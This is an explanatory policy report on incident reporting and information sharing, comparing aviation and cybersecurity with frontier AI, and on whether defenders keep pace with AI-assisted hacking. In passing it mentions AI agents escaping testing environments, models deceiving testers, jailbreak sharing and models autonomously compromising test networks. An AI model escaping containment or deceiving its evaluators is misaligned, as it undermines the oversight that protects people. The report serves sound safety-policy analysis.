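Between INPO's inspections, a nuclear plant's own workers are the most likely to notice a new fault, and other plants can learn about it only if those workers tell someone. Airlines and computer security teams have spent decades trying to make such warnings routine. In 2025, frontier AI companies signed their first formal agreement to do the same.

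### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates three activities that people often confuse:

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Continuously | After an event that meets a set definition | As soon as someone identifies an incident |
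| Who is involved | Companies, researchers and governments tell one another | A company tells an authority | The company's own teams, with outside help if necessary |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Oversight | Containing the damage and recovering |
| Usual basis | Voluntary | A legal duty | The company's own plans |

Suppose a company discovers a trick that makes its model give advice on building weapons. Telling its rivals so that they can check their own models is information sharing. If somebody has already used the trick to cause harm, the law may require the company to report the incident to a regulator. Blocking the trick and closing the attacker's account are part of responding to the incident.

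Combining voluntary sharing with mandatory reporting can discourage companies from disclosing weaknesses. A company will share a weakness only if it trusts the others not to use the information against it. If telling an industry forum about the weakness also triggered a legal duty to report it, the company would have good reason to tell the forum less. When the definition of a reportable incident is very broad, regulators also receive so many minor reports that they may overlook the serious ones. The Forum would therefore leave most near misses to voluntary sharing.

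That would suit the Forum's members, who could then decide which near misses to disclose to others. Aviation shows that a government can require some reports and encourage others. American airlines must tell the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, about certain dangerous events, such as a fire in flight, even if nobody is hurt. Pilots report smaller mistakes voluntarily to a different agency.

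### Why pilots confess to NASA

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots but had no regular way to warn pilots at other airlines.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to an agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the FAA arranged for NASA, which has no power to punish them, to collect the reports.

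A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic sends NASA an account of what went wrong. Analysts read it and may call the sender for more details. They remove anything that could identify the sender and return the part of the form with the sender's name as proof of filing. If the report describes an urgent hazard, they alert the FAA or whoever else can fix it. They add many of the anonymous reports to a public database.

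In return, the sender gets limited immunity. If the FAA learns from another source that a pilot broke a rule, it can still record the violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence if:

- the pilot sent NASA a report within 10 days
- the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime or accident
- it did not show that the pilot was unfit to fly
- the FAA had found no other violation by the pilot in the previous five years

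These conditions protect people who make honest mistakes without excusing recklessness. They also give pilots a selfish reason to report, which may be why NASA receives around 100,000 reports a year. But the number of reports about a hazard doesn't measure how common it is, because people choose what to report and are more likely to report when they fear a penalty.

### Turning accident data into agreed repairs

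Recording mistakes in a database does not ensure that anyone fixes what caused them. In 1997 a White House commission called for an 80% cut in the rate of fatal airline accidents within ten years. The FAA, NASA, airlines, manufacturers and unions then formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team.

The team studied one type of accident at a time. Its analysts reviewed past crashes and listed everything that might have prevented each one. They estimated how much of the total risk each measure would remove and compared that with its cost. The members then agreed on a set of measures, and each took responsibility for those within its control. Later the team checked whether members had carried them out and whether the risk had fallen.

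One of the team's earliest subjects was the kind of crash that happened near Dulles, in which pilots fly a working aircraft into the ground. The team backed better training, better approach procedures and warning systems that compare an aircraft's position with a map of the terrain. The FAA also made these systems compulsory on airliners.

According to the FAA, the fatality risk in American commercial aviation fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. The FAA attributes only part of this fall to the team's cooperative work, which it credits "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". No comparable group of airlines stayed outside the scheme, and flying also became safer in many other countries.

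Fatal crashes are also so rare that chance affects the figures. If the underlying rate were one a year, 37% of years would still have none. In February 2009, just after the period ended, a Colgan Air flight crashed near Buffalo and killed 50 people.

The evidence from particular types of accident is more convincing. Airliners with terrain warning systems very rarely fly into the ground, which links a specific fix to the danger it was meant to address. Cooperation probably contributed to the 83%, but nobody can say how much.

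### What reporting missed on the 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX entered service in May 2017 with new software that pushed the nose down if a sensor showed it was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing did not describe it in the pilots' manuals. On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor repeatedly triggered the software on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The plane crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people aboard. Less than five months later the software contributed to an Ethiopian Airlines crash that killed another 157 people.

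The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same trouble on the same aircraft. They regained control by switching off the motor that moves part of the tail, and flew on to Jakarta. Indonesian investigators found that the captain's written report left out some of the most alarming symptoms and didn't mention that the crew had switched off the motor. He could not have named the software responsible, because Boeing had not told pilots it existed. Mechanics worked on the problems he had listed, and the aircraft crashed on its next flight the following morning.

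In 2017 Boeing engineers found that an alert meant to show when a plane's two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the planes. The company planned to fix this in a later update and did not tell the FAA or the airlines until after the first crash. In 2021 it admitted to US prosecutors that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the nose-down software.

Even a fatal accident did not lead to a repair in time to prevent a second. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that the fault could cause about 15 more crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody corrected it. The agency reminded pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software.

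Pilot reporting works best for hazards that occur many times before they kill anyone. The 737 MAX had been in service for only 17 months when the first one crashed, and its most dangerous flaw was in a design that only the manufacturer fully understood. Frontier AI companies are in a similar position to Boeing, because their customers may see strange behaviour without knowing its cause. Both 737 MAX crashes involved foreign airlines, so they would not have affected the American safety figures.

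Sometimes warnings exist and nobody acts on them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. In data the FAA already had, investigators then found 85 occasions in just over three years when a helicopter and an airliner near that airport had come within 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a duty to report incidents does not create the capacity to respond to them.

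### Warning centres for each industry

Computer security has relied on companies to warn one another. In 1998 President Clinton directed officials to encourage the private sector to set up a single national Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or ISAC. Industries preferred their own, and by 2017 there were more than 20, according to *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Governance Structures* (Sedenberg and Dempsey, 2018).

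ISACs mostly pass on technical clues to an attack, such as the address of a computer the attackers used or the name of a malicious file. A bank that receives such a clue can block the address or search its network for the file.

The financial industry's Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC) is the usual example of success. Banks compete, but they also trade with one another and lose money if a trading partner's systems fail. Many of their security staff worked in New York and knew each other. By October 2017 the centre had 7,000 members.

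That growth had a drawback. Sedenberg and Dempsey interviewed 16 security practitioners and experts, and concluded that members become less willing to share sensitive information as a group gets larger. In 2016 eight of the largest American banks formed a smaller group of their own. Some of the frankest exchanges happen in small, secretive groups of individuals, where a newcomer may need several members to vouch for them. A small company without such contacts may have to buy its warnings from a security firm.

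Sedenberg and Dempsey found it hard to assess how effective ISACs are. The Heartbleed experiment showed that a direct warning makes some operators patch sooner, but there seems to be no similar experiment on whether joining an ISAC reduces break-ins.

### Receiving without giving

Companies benefit from each other's warnings, but a company that gives one takes a risk, and most of the benefit goes to other companies. The warning may reveal a weakness to attackers, frighten customers or help somebody sue the company that gave it.

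Suppose ten companies each have one useful warning to share every year. Sharing it costs the company $1 million in expected lawsuits, leaks and embarrassment, and saves each of the other nine $300,000. If all ten share, each gains $2.7 million from the others' warnings and loses $1 million by sharing its own, a net gain of $1.7 million. A company that stays silent while the others share keeps the full $2.7 million. If every company reasons this way, none of them shares, and each misses out on the $1.7 million.

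This problem is harder to solve than the one facing Kunreuther and Heal's airlines, which would each choose to screen luggage if the other did. A company does better by withholding its warnings even when every other company shares theirs. Legal protection helps only partly. If it cut the cost of giving a warning from $1 million to $400,000, a company would still save $400,000 by keeping quiet.

A group can change the result by excluding members that don't contribute. The silent company would then gain nothing, compared with $1.7 million if it shared. The Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of security companies, requires every member to contribute information daily. But a group can count contributions more easily than it can detect withheld information, and the most embarrassing warnings may also be the most useful.

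NASA's system instead gives the individual who made the mistake an incentive to report. A pilot who reports gets protection from a penalty whether or not anyone else reports.

### The 2015 law and its lapses

Congress tried to make sharing less risky for companies with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The law protects companies from lawsuits when they share "cyber threat indicators", meaning signs of an attack or a weakness, and "defensive measures" against them. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) explains that the law also exempts such sharing from competition law, keeps the information out of public records requests and preserves companies' trade secrets. Regulators generally cannot use the information to punish the company that provided it.

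Sedenberg and Dempsey found no evidence that the law had increased sharing. It reduced companies' legal risk, but not their fear of bad publicity or of attackers learning about their weaknesses. After Edward Snowden revealed the extent of government surveillance in 2013, some companies also hesitated to be seen giving the government anything. Their study appeared when the law was still new and relied on a few interviews, but later figures from the government's sharing service are no more encouraging.

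The law required the Department of Homeland Security to run a system for exchanging threat indicators, and the department offers an automated feed. The Internet Governance Project reports that participation in the feed has fallen by 65% since its 2020 peak. In 2024 only 18 federal and 87 other participants remained. One private platform supplied 89% of the indicators in the feed's public collection. Many recipients ignored indicators that lacked the context to judge whether acting on them was safe.

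The law also protects companies that share through ISACs or directly with one another, so low use of the feed does not prove that the law is useless. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) credits the law with enabling a stronger response to Salt Typhoon, a group of Chinese state hackers that broke into American telephone networks. Companies and the FBI worked together to contain the group and shared what they learned with 80 other countries. It is unclear whether they would have cooperated without the law.

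Two lapses in the law provide a weak test of its effect on sharing. It expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress renewed it on 12 November. It lapsed again at the end of January 2026, until President Trump signed another renewal on 3 February. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* reported that the first lapse seemed to have had only a limited effect on sharing. Companies may not have needed the protection, or they may have kept sharing because they expected Congress to restore it. A permanent expiry could affect them more than a gap of six weeks.

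The law is now due to expire on 11 December 2026. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the defence bill passed by the House would extend it through 2035, but in early November the Senate had not begun debating its own version. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, has held up a long extension because he wants it to address free speech, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026).

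### What frontier AI companies tell one another

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks information and incident sharing second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness. More than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields contributed to the ranking.

The main channel between frontier AI companies is an agreement that the Frontier Model Forum's members signed in March 2025. The members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Information has to belong to one of three categories:

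- **Vulnerabilities:** weaknesses in a model or its safeguards, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's restrictions
- **Threats:** attempts to break into or manipulate models, and the people behind them
- **Capabilities of concern:** abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make biological weapons, attacking computers or acting without human control

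Recipients may use the information only for nine safety and security purposes, such as strengthening safeguards, designing tests, planning for incidents or training a model to correct a known safety problem. These limits should make companies less afraid that a rival will use their warnings to improve its products. But the limits are hard to enforce, because an engineer who learns how another company's model acquired a dangerous skill will still know it when working on something else.

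In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, details of vulnerabilities and improved safety procedures, and that this had helped them make their models more secure. Members had also used their information-sharing agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity requests that could have harmless or dangerous purposes.

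Sharing warnings is probably most useful for jailbreaks. Kim and colleagues found that AI models often make the same mistakes, so a trick that defeats one company's model may well defeat another's. But outsiders cannot measure how much the agreement has helped. The Forum's update does not report how many warnings members exchanged, how quickly they acted on them or how many of the flaws they would have found anyway. The Forum could publish the typical time between one member finding a serious jailbreak and the others blocking it, without revealing how any jailbreak works.

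The agreement also leaves out xAI and the Chinese developers of leading open-weight models. The Forum plans to try sharing information with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers, but potential victims might still not be warned. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that companies often disclosed their agents' escapes from testing environments weeks or months later, and in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them. The companies may have warned one another sooner, but that would not have helped an outside organisation whose systems an agent was attacking.

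Legal uncertainty gives companies another reason not to share information. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, asked Congress for clear guidance on what companies can share under competition and export control law (Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*). The Internet Governance Project calls such legal obstacles a myth, because US competition authorities have long said that properly designed exchanges of cybersecurity information are lawful.

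That reassurance probably applies better to a malicious web address than to the abilities of an unreleased model, which rivals would like to know for commercial reasons. The 2015 law has a similar limit. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025) explains that the law protects information about AI only if it counts as a cyber threat indicator or a defensive measure. A jailbreak used in an attack on a computer network might qualify, but evidence that a model could help make a pathogen, or had deceived its testers, might not.

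### The proposed centre for AI threats

In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for an AI-ISAC, a centre for sharing information about threats to AI security. Cybersecurity Dive notes that it would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than an industry. AI companies would probably exchange warnings through it and brief the government, which could then alert hospitals, power companies and other likely targets.

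This would reach many organisations that the Forum's agreement leaves out, but it does not appear to have launched by early December 2026. In February Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said that a draft plan was going through government departments and that there was no timetable. He wanted to get the design right so that the industry would not feel the need to create a separate group later.

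Some existing centres think they could share AI threat information themselves. IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's centre, argues for this in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, and Meserole also says that building on trusted relationships would be faster than starting again. Both speak for organisations that already run such channels, but their argument fits the history of the financial ISAC, which relied on people who knew one another. Existing centres might be worse at noticing an AI problem that affects several industries at once.

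Neither approach would help much if the recipients could not use the warnings. Since 2003 a separate ISAC has served state and local governments, many of which cannot afford large security teams. According to a May 2026 letter of complaint published by Senate Democrats, the Department of Homeland Security suspended the ISAC's federal funding in 2025 while planning a new model of support.

An AI-ISAC would also concentrate on security threats. Unless its founders defined its work more broadly, it could miss a model that misbehaved during training without an attacker's involvement. Existing federal guidance on sharing AI cybersecurity information explicitly leaves out risks to human life, health, property and the environment.

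### Gold Eagle

The White House launched Gold Eagle, the federal clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that President Trump ordered in June, on 14 July 2026. The Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department run it with companies that volunteer (National Law Review, *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*).

AI tools can find software flaws much faster than people can sort through them, and several companies may report the same one. Gold Eagle collects the reports, checks that the flaws are real and removes duplicates. It then decides which are most urgent and passes them to the software's makers and users. According to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, it does this through a disclosure platform run by Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, the home of the first computer emergency response team.

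The Internet Governance Project, which opposes the clearinghouse, expects it to repeat the failure of the automated feed, slow the sharing of vulnerabilities and give the government more control over AI. The group would rather see defenders get direct access to powerful models, as they did in Anthropic's Project Glasswing.

The feed's poor record is a fair warning about participation, but the feed sent out many clues with little explanation, whereas Gold Eagle is supposed to check reports and rank them by urgency. The emergency response team's long experience of coordinating patches is a closer and more encouraging precedent. Glasswing is not entirely decentralised either, since one company chose who could use the model. The Internet Governance Project accepts that Glasswing's club-like arrangement needs to change.

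Security is a stronger objection to Gold Eagle, because a collection of serious, unpatched flaws would be extremely useful to a thief. At the launch, the administration had not said how it would protect sensitive data or which agency would manage daily operations, as SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) pointed out.

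Gold Eagle also depends on the 2015 law. Federal News Network reports that in July several industry associations told House leaders Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally at risk" without the law's protections. If Congress lets the law expire on 11 December, the government might be able to replace some of those protections with contracts. Even with the law in place, Gold Eagle cannot order anybody to install a patch. Companies have to report active attacks through other channels, and the clearinghouse could not send a model's tendency to deceive people to a supplier for repair, as it could a software flaw.

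### Protection for companies that report

Compulsory reporting makes companies share information they might otherwise withhold, but it can also make them less willing to look for problems or describe them fully. An Australian parliamentary committee proposed a partial remedy in its final report on AI, summarised in Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026). Companies would have to tell certain authorities about possible unauthorised activity. Regulators could not use that information to penalise them, but could still investigate independently and impose penalties for what they found.

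Like NASA's system, this keeps the report separate from the punishment, but it offers less protection. A pilot who qualifies for immunity escapes the penalty even if the FAA learns about the mistake from another source. An AI company would lose its protection as soon as a regulator found evidence independently. The weaker protection seems reasonable, because a company's failure could harm many people and the company should not be able to escape every penalty by reporting promptly. However, companies and regulators may argue about whether an investigation was independent if the report prompted it.

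The committee's recommendations are not law, and the Australian government has yet to settle the details of its own plan for compulsory reporting. In November, Trump's AI task force in the United States discussed national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents, CNA reports. The task force also discussed how operators of essential services, such as banks and power companies, could disclose attacks and weaknesses without fear of legal consequences.

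Legal protection can make a company more willing to report what it knows, but it cannot help with incidents the company never notices. A company that wanted to hide a serious failure might also still decide it was safer to say nothing. Regulators would need other ways to discover those cases, such as outside evaluators, reports from victims and protection for employees who speak up.

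## Whether defenders can keep pace with AI-assisted attackers

A warning about a software flaw is useful only if defenders can act on it before attackers do. In 2026, AI made finding flaws much quicker and cheaper for both sides, while repairs still depended mostly on people.

### How speed changes the number of exposed machines

Suppose a software maker releases a patch, and half of the remaining vulnerable computers get it every 30 days. After *t* days, the share still exposed is 0.5^(*t*/30). An attack that appears on day 30 finds 50% of the computers exposed, and one that appears on day 1 finds 98%. Other patching speeds give these results:

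| Time to patch half of the remaining computers | Exposed on day 1 | Exposed on day 5 | Exposed on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 days | 99% | 94% | 69% |
| 30 days | 98% | 89% | 50% |
| 5 days | 87% | 50% | 2% |
| 1 day | 50% | 3% | Almost none |

Modest improvements in patching speed do little against a very early attack. If owners patched half of the remaining unpatched computers every 15 days, 95% would still be exposed to an attack on day 1. Automatic updates can be fast enough, but they also spread mistakes quickly, as happened with CrowdStrike's faulty update.

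The 55-day row uses the patching time that Verizon measured in 2024 for flaws on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities. Attacks now seem to come sooner. The security company Rapid7 found that the median time between a flaw's publication and its appearance on CISA's list fell from 8.5 days to 5 in one year, according to FOSSA, which sells software security tools. At Verizon's patching speed, the share of machines still exposed when a flaw is listed would rise from 90% to 94%. The increase is small because attacks already came long before most owners had patched.

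Rapid7's measure is rough. CISA lists a flaw only when it has evidence of an attack, so the first attacks must come before the listing, and CISA may simply have become quicker at listing flaws. The calculation also assumes that a patch exists, but if an attacker finds a flaw before the software's maker does, every machine running the software is exposed.

### What early access has achieved

Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried to help defenders by giving them early access to models with strong hacking abilities. Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 with about 50 partners, which build and maintain software that much of the internet relies on. The partners could use Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from the public for fear of misuse. In June, Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations that could meet its security requirements, according to its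 *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of Anthropic's three levels of access.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the project's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model.

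Progress has been much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Its May figures come from a dashboard that Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026) quoted at the time. The later figures for reports and patches come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

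| Flaws in open-source software | May 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws that AI found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported flaws known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |

On these figures, the number of reported flaws without a known patch rose from about 1,500 to about 4,500. Anthropic thinks it misses some patches, because maintainers do not always announce them.

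VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, takes a harsher view in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It compares the 37,966 possible flaws with the 217 that Anthropic's separate public ledger lists as fixed, and says this looks like a "staggering failure". The comparison is too severe, since maintainers cannot fix flaws that nobody has told them about. Outside reviewers had checked only 6,376 of the possible flaws by early November and confirmed 6,009, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). Of the flaws Anthropic had reported, maintainers had fixed about 12% by Anthropic's higher count and 4% by the ledger. VulnCheck suspects that an error in the ledger inflates the number reported, but even so, most of the reported flaws probably remained open.

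Many of the flaws were also less serious than the model's ratings indicated. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, reports that among flaws assessed by both the model and maintainers, the model rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings. Anthropic has since started a service that sends maintainers findings without human review. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of its 34 published reports. Checking false alarms leaves volunteers less time for real repairs.

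Attackers are known to have used only 2 of the 442 published vulnerabilities that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic. That may be because the flaws were not very useful to attackers or because defenders fixed them in time, but the count alone is not enough to tell which.

Companies fix their own code faster because they do not have to persuade a volunteer to act. Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Its business customers used one of its publicly available models to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, mostly in software they controlled.

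OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme began as a pilot in February 2026. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) says the company expanded it in April to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) explains that OpenAI puts less emphasis on restricting what its models can do and more on checking who uses them. Since June, approved security companies have been able to use the models in services for their own customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). This could help organisations that have no security team and would never apply for access themselves. To show how much safer software has become, OpenAI would need to count the flaws that people with access found and fixed, not just the number of people with access.

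### Shorter deadlines for repairs

Defenders also have less time before somebody else finds the same flaw. From January 2027, Anthropic will normally publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, instead of 90 (*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026). Google's Project Zero will cut its 90-day deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028 (Infosecurity Magazine, *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*, 2026).

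A long private deadline makes sense if nobody else is likely to find the flaw in the meantime. RAND's 2017 estimate implies that outsiders would rediscover only about 1.4% of secret flaws in 90 days. Anthropic now sees more rediscovery as models improve. Duplicates in its ledger rose from 2 in September to 1,670 in early November. Anthropic updates the ledger rarely and in large batches, so the timing of updates probably explains some of the increase, but the rise is still consistent with its explanation.

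Shorter deadlines will put more pressure on software makers, but they may make flaws public before anyone has fixed them. Anthropic said in May that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, which would fit within 30 days. But that average can include only flaws that maintainers had already patched. Some serious flaws have since passed the 90-day deadline, and Anthropic has given their maintainers another 30 days. It will negotiate longer deadlines for software that is hard to update, such as power and water control systems.

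### What attackers did with AI

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Attackers combined automated tools with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to other models. The centre considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind. It said good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

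Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). In the spring it received fewer than 200 a month, or fewer than 7 a day. AI is a suspected factor in many of the breaches, but the total does not show how many involved it. The total may also count one attack several times, because a break-in at a shared supplier could lead several customers to file reports.

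Controlled tests show more clearly what the models can do. On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results for its hardest simulated company network in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Both OpenAI models took over the network without human help in every run they completed, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. In April, Mythos Preview had become the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended test network. The December network was hardened, and its designers had not deliberately left a way in.

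The test was easier than a real attack because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. Staff watching for intruders might have stopped the models. But many organisations have nobody watching at night, or at all, and for them the test is more realistic.

### Why poorly defended organisations are most exposed

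Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that many organisations, which they call "trailing-edge", have escaped attack mainly because skilled criminals are scarce. These organisations run old software, employ few security staff and install patches slowly, which can seem sensible to their managers as long as attackers have more profitable targets.

Suppose an attack on a small company has a 20% chance of producing a $20,000 ransom, so the attacker can expect $4,000 on average. If the attack takes $10,000 of skilled labour, the attacker would expect to lose money. If AI cuts that cost to $500, the attack becomes profitable, even though the company's defences are no worse than before. The attacker can also try thousands of similar companies at once.

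The costs in AISI's tests suggest that AI-assisted attacks are becoming realistic. One simulated 32-step attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. A full-length attempt at it with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, cost about $46, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* GLM-5.2 got stuck partway through, but newer models are more capable.

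Many organisations are not ready for AI-assisted attacks. Murphy and Stone cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% had adopted two-factor authentication, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year. Some businesses without a policy may still get automatic updates, so the share that install updates within two weeks is probably higher than 32%.

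Operators of essential services can find patching hard even when they take security seriously. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe systems that must run continuously, include old equipment and allow little time for testing. A water company cannot always restart its control system on the day a patch arrives. Meserole told Congress in June that small operators in water, energy, health care and local government were particularly vulnerable because automation would make them worth attacking.

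The British warning supports the view that most of the remaining risk falls on weaker organisations. If basic precautions would have stopped nearly all the attacks, those that succeeded probably hit organisations that hadn't taken them. Attackers may still reach well-defended companies through a supplier, as they did through SolarWinds.

Murphy and Stone expect many trailing-edge organisations to invest only after attacks have seriously damaged them, though help could come sooner. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that Congress fund repairs for open-source projects, small businesses and local utilities, and that large technology companies give them tools and expertise. Such help would do most for organisations whose failures mainly hurt other people.

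### How long a head start lasts

Early access gives defenders an advantage only until attackers can use an equally capable model. Developers cannot cut off attackers who have downloaded a model, so the time open-weight models take to match the early-access model is a rough measure of how long the advantage lasts.

AISI estimated in July that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The US government's testers at CAISI (2026) reached a similar result, finding that GLM-5.2, released in June, had cyber abilities similar to those of a closed model released in February. In October the research group Epoch AI put the gap at 6 to 7 months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

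Raschka's December estimate of about three months is shorter partly because he measured general ability, not cybersecurity. He also compared open-weight models with closed models that the public could already use, so his estimate leaves out the extra time defenders get when they have early access to an unreleased model.

Glasswing's original head start lasted about five months. Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was so capable at hacking that the company delayed releasing its parameters by two weeks to strengthen its safeguards. Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026) describes a comparison in which the model built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. By late September, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that models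 comparable to Mythos Preview had arrived.

Suppose defenders find a flaw on the first day of the head start, spend 30 days checking and reporting it, and wait 14 days for a patch, which owners then install at the speed Verizon measured. If attackers get a comparable model after three months, 56% of machines will still be exposed. After six months, 18% will be. If defenders find the flaw two months into a six-month head start, 38% of machines will still be exposed when it ends. If nobody has written a patch by then, all of them will be.

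A few extra months are therefore valuable only if defenders use them to fix flaws as well as find them. Access should go first to defenders who can protect many others, such as the makers of operating systems and browsers that update automatically. Organisations that rely on unusual or abandoned software will gain little from a head start of any likely length.

The danger may also be less than the tests suggest. Blanco reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert observed that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after its release. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open-weight models. But investigators often cannot tell which model an attacker used, and criminals may need time to build tools around a new one. The rise that Britain reported began in September, shortly after GLM-5.3 became available. That timing suggests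 a possible link, but Britain did not attribute the rise to the model in its warning.

### Whether defenders eventually win

Anthropic expects models like Mythos Preview to make software much safer in the long run, because developers will find flaws before release. Murphy and Stone take the mathematical basis for this argument from a 2019 analysis by Garfinkel and Dafoe. A program that nobody changes has a finite number of flaws, so a defender who looks hard enough can find nearly all of them.

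Imagine a program with 100 flaws. Attackers and the maker independently find the same share of them, and the maker fixes whatever it finds. If each side finds 10%, attackers know of 10 flaws and the maker has fixed one of those, so attackers can use 9. If each finds 50%, attackers can use 25. At 90% the number falls back to 9, and at 99% it is about 1. Equal progress by both sides therefore makes the program less safe at first and safer later.

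The correlated errors that Kim and colleagues measured would help the defender here. If attackers use a model similar to the one the maker has already used, they will mostly find flaws that the maker has fixed.

The calculation looks much worse for a trailing-edge organisation. If attackers find 90% of the flaws in its software and defenders fix only 10%, attackers can use 81% of them. Murphy and Stone mainly object that the optimistic view assumes defenders will make the effort.

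Software keeps changing, and CSIS cites experts who warn that AI-written code introduces new vulnerabilities more than 10% of the time. A better model may also find flaws that an earlier one missed, as Mythos Preview apparently did in Firefox. If each new generation of models exposes another large set of flaws, the dangerous period could start again every few months.

Both sides could be right about different organisations. A browser maker can search its code with the newest model and update its users automatically, so it may already be past the period of greatest risk. A hospital with old equipment may still be years from that point. CSIS expects defenders to be severely vulnerable until they have fully adopted AI tools, and thinks attackers may move faster during that time. Safer software later would not undo the harm done in the meantime, such as a patient dying because a hospital's systems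 were down.

Better data would show which way things are going:

| What to measure | If defenders are pulling ahead | If attackers are |
|---|---|---|
| Serious flaws that a new model finds in code an older model has checked | Fewer with each model | As many or more |
| Reported flaws without a patch | The backlog shrinks | The backlog grows |
| Time to patch half of machines, compared with time to the first attack | Patching comes first | Attacks come first |
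| Break-ins per 1,000 small organisations | Fewer, even if attempts increase | More |

For now, the first three measures favour attackers, although the Firefox result covers only one product and the backlog covers only Anthropic's open-source reports. The fourth matters most to the public but is the hardest to judge from current figures. Japan's total, for example, combines large and small organisations. Regulators could make these figures more useful by recording each victim's size and whether a patch was available before the break-in. If most victims had not installed an old patch, organisations would need help with updates. If attackers were mostly using flaws that nobody else knew about, faster patching would not have helped, and software makers would need to find more flaws before release.

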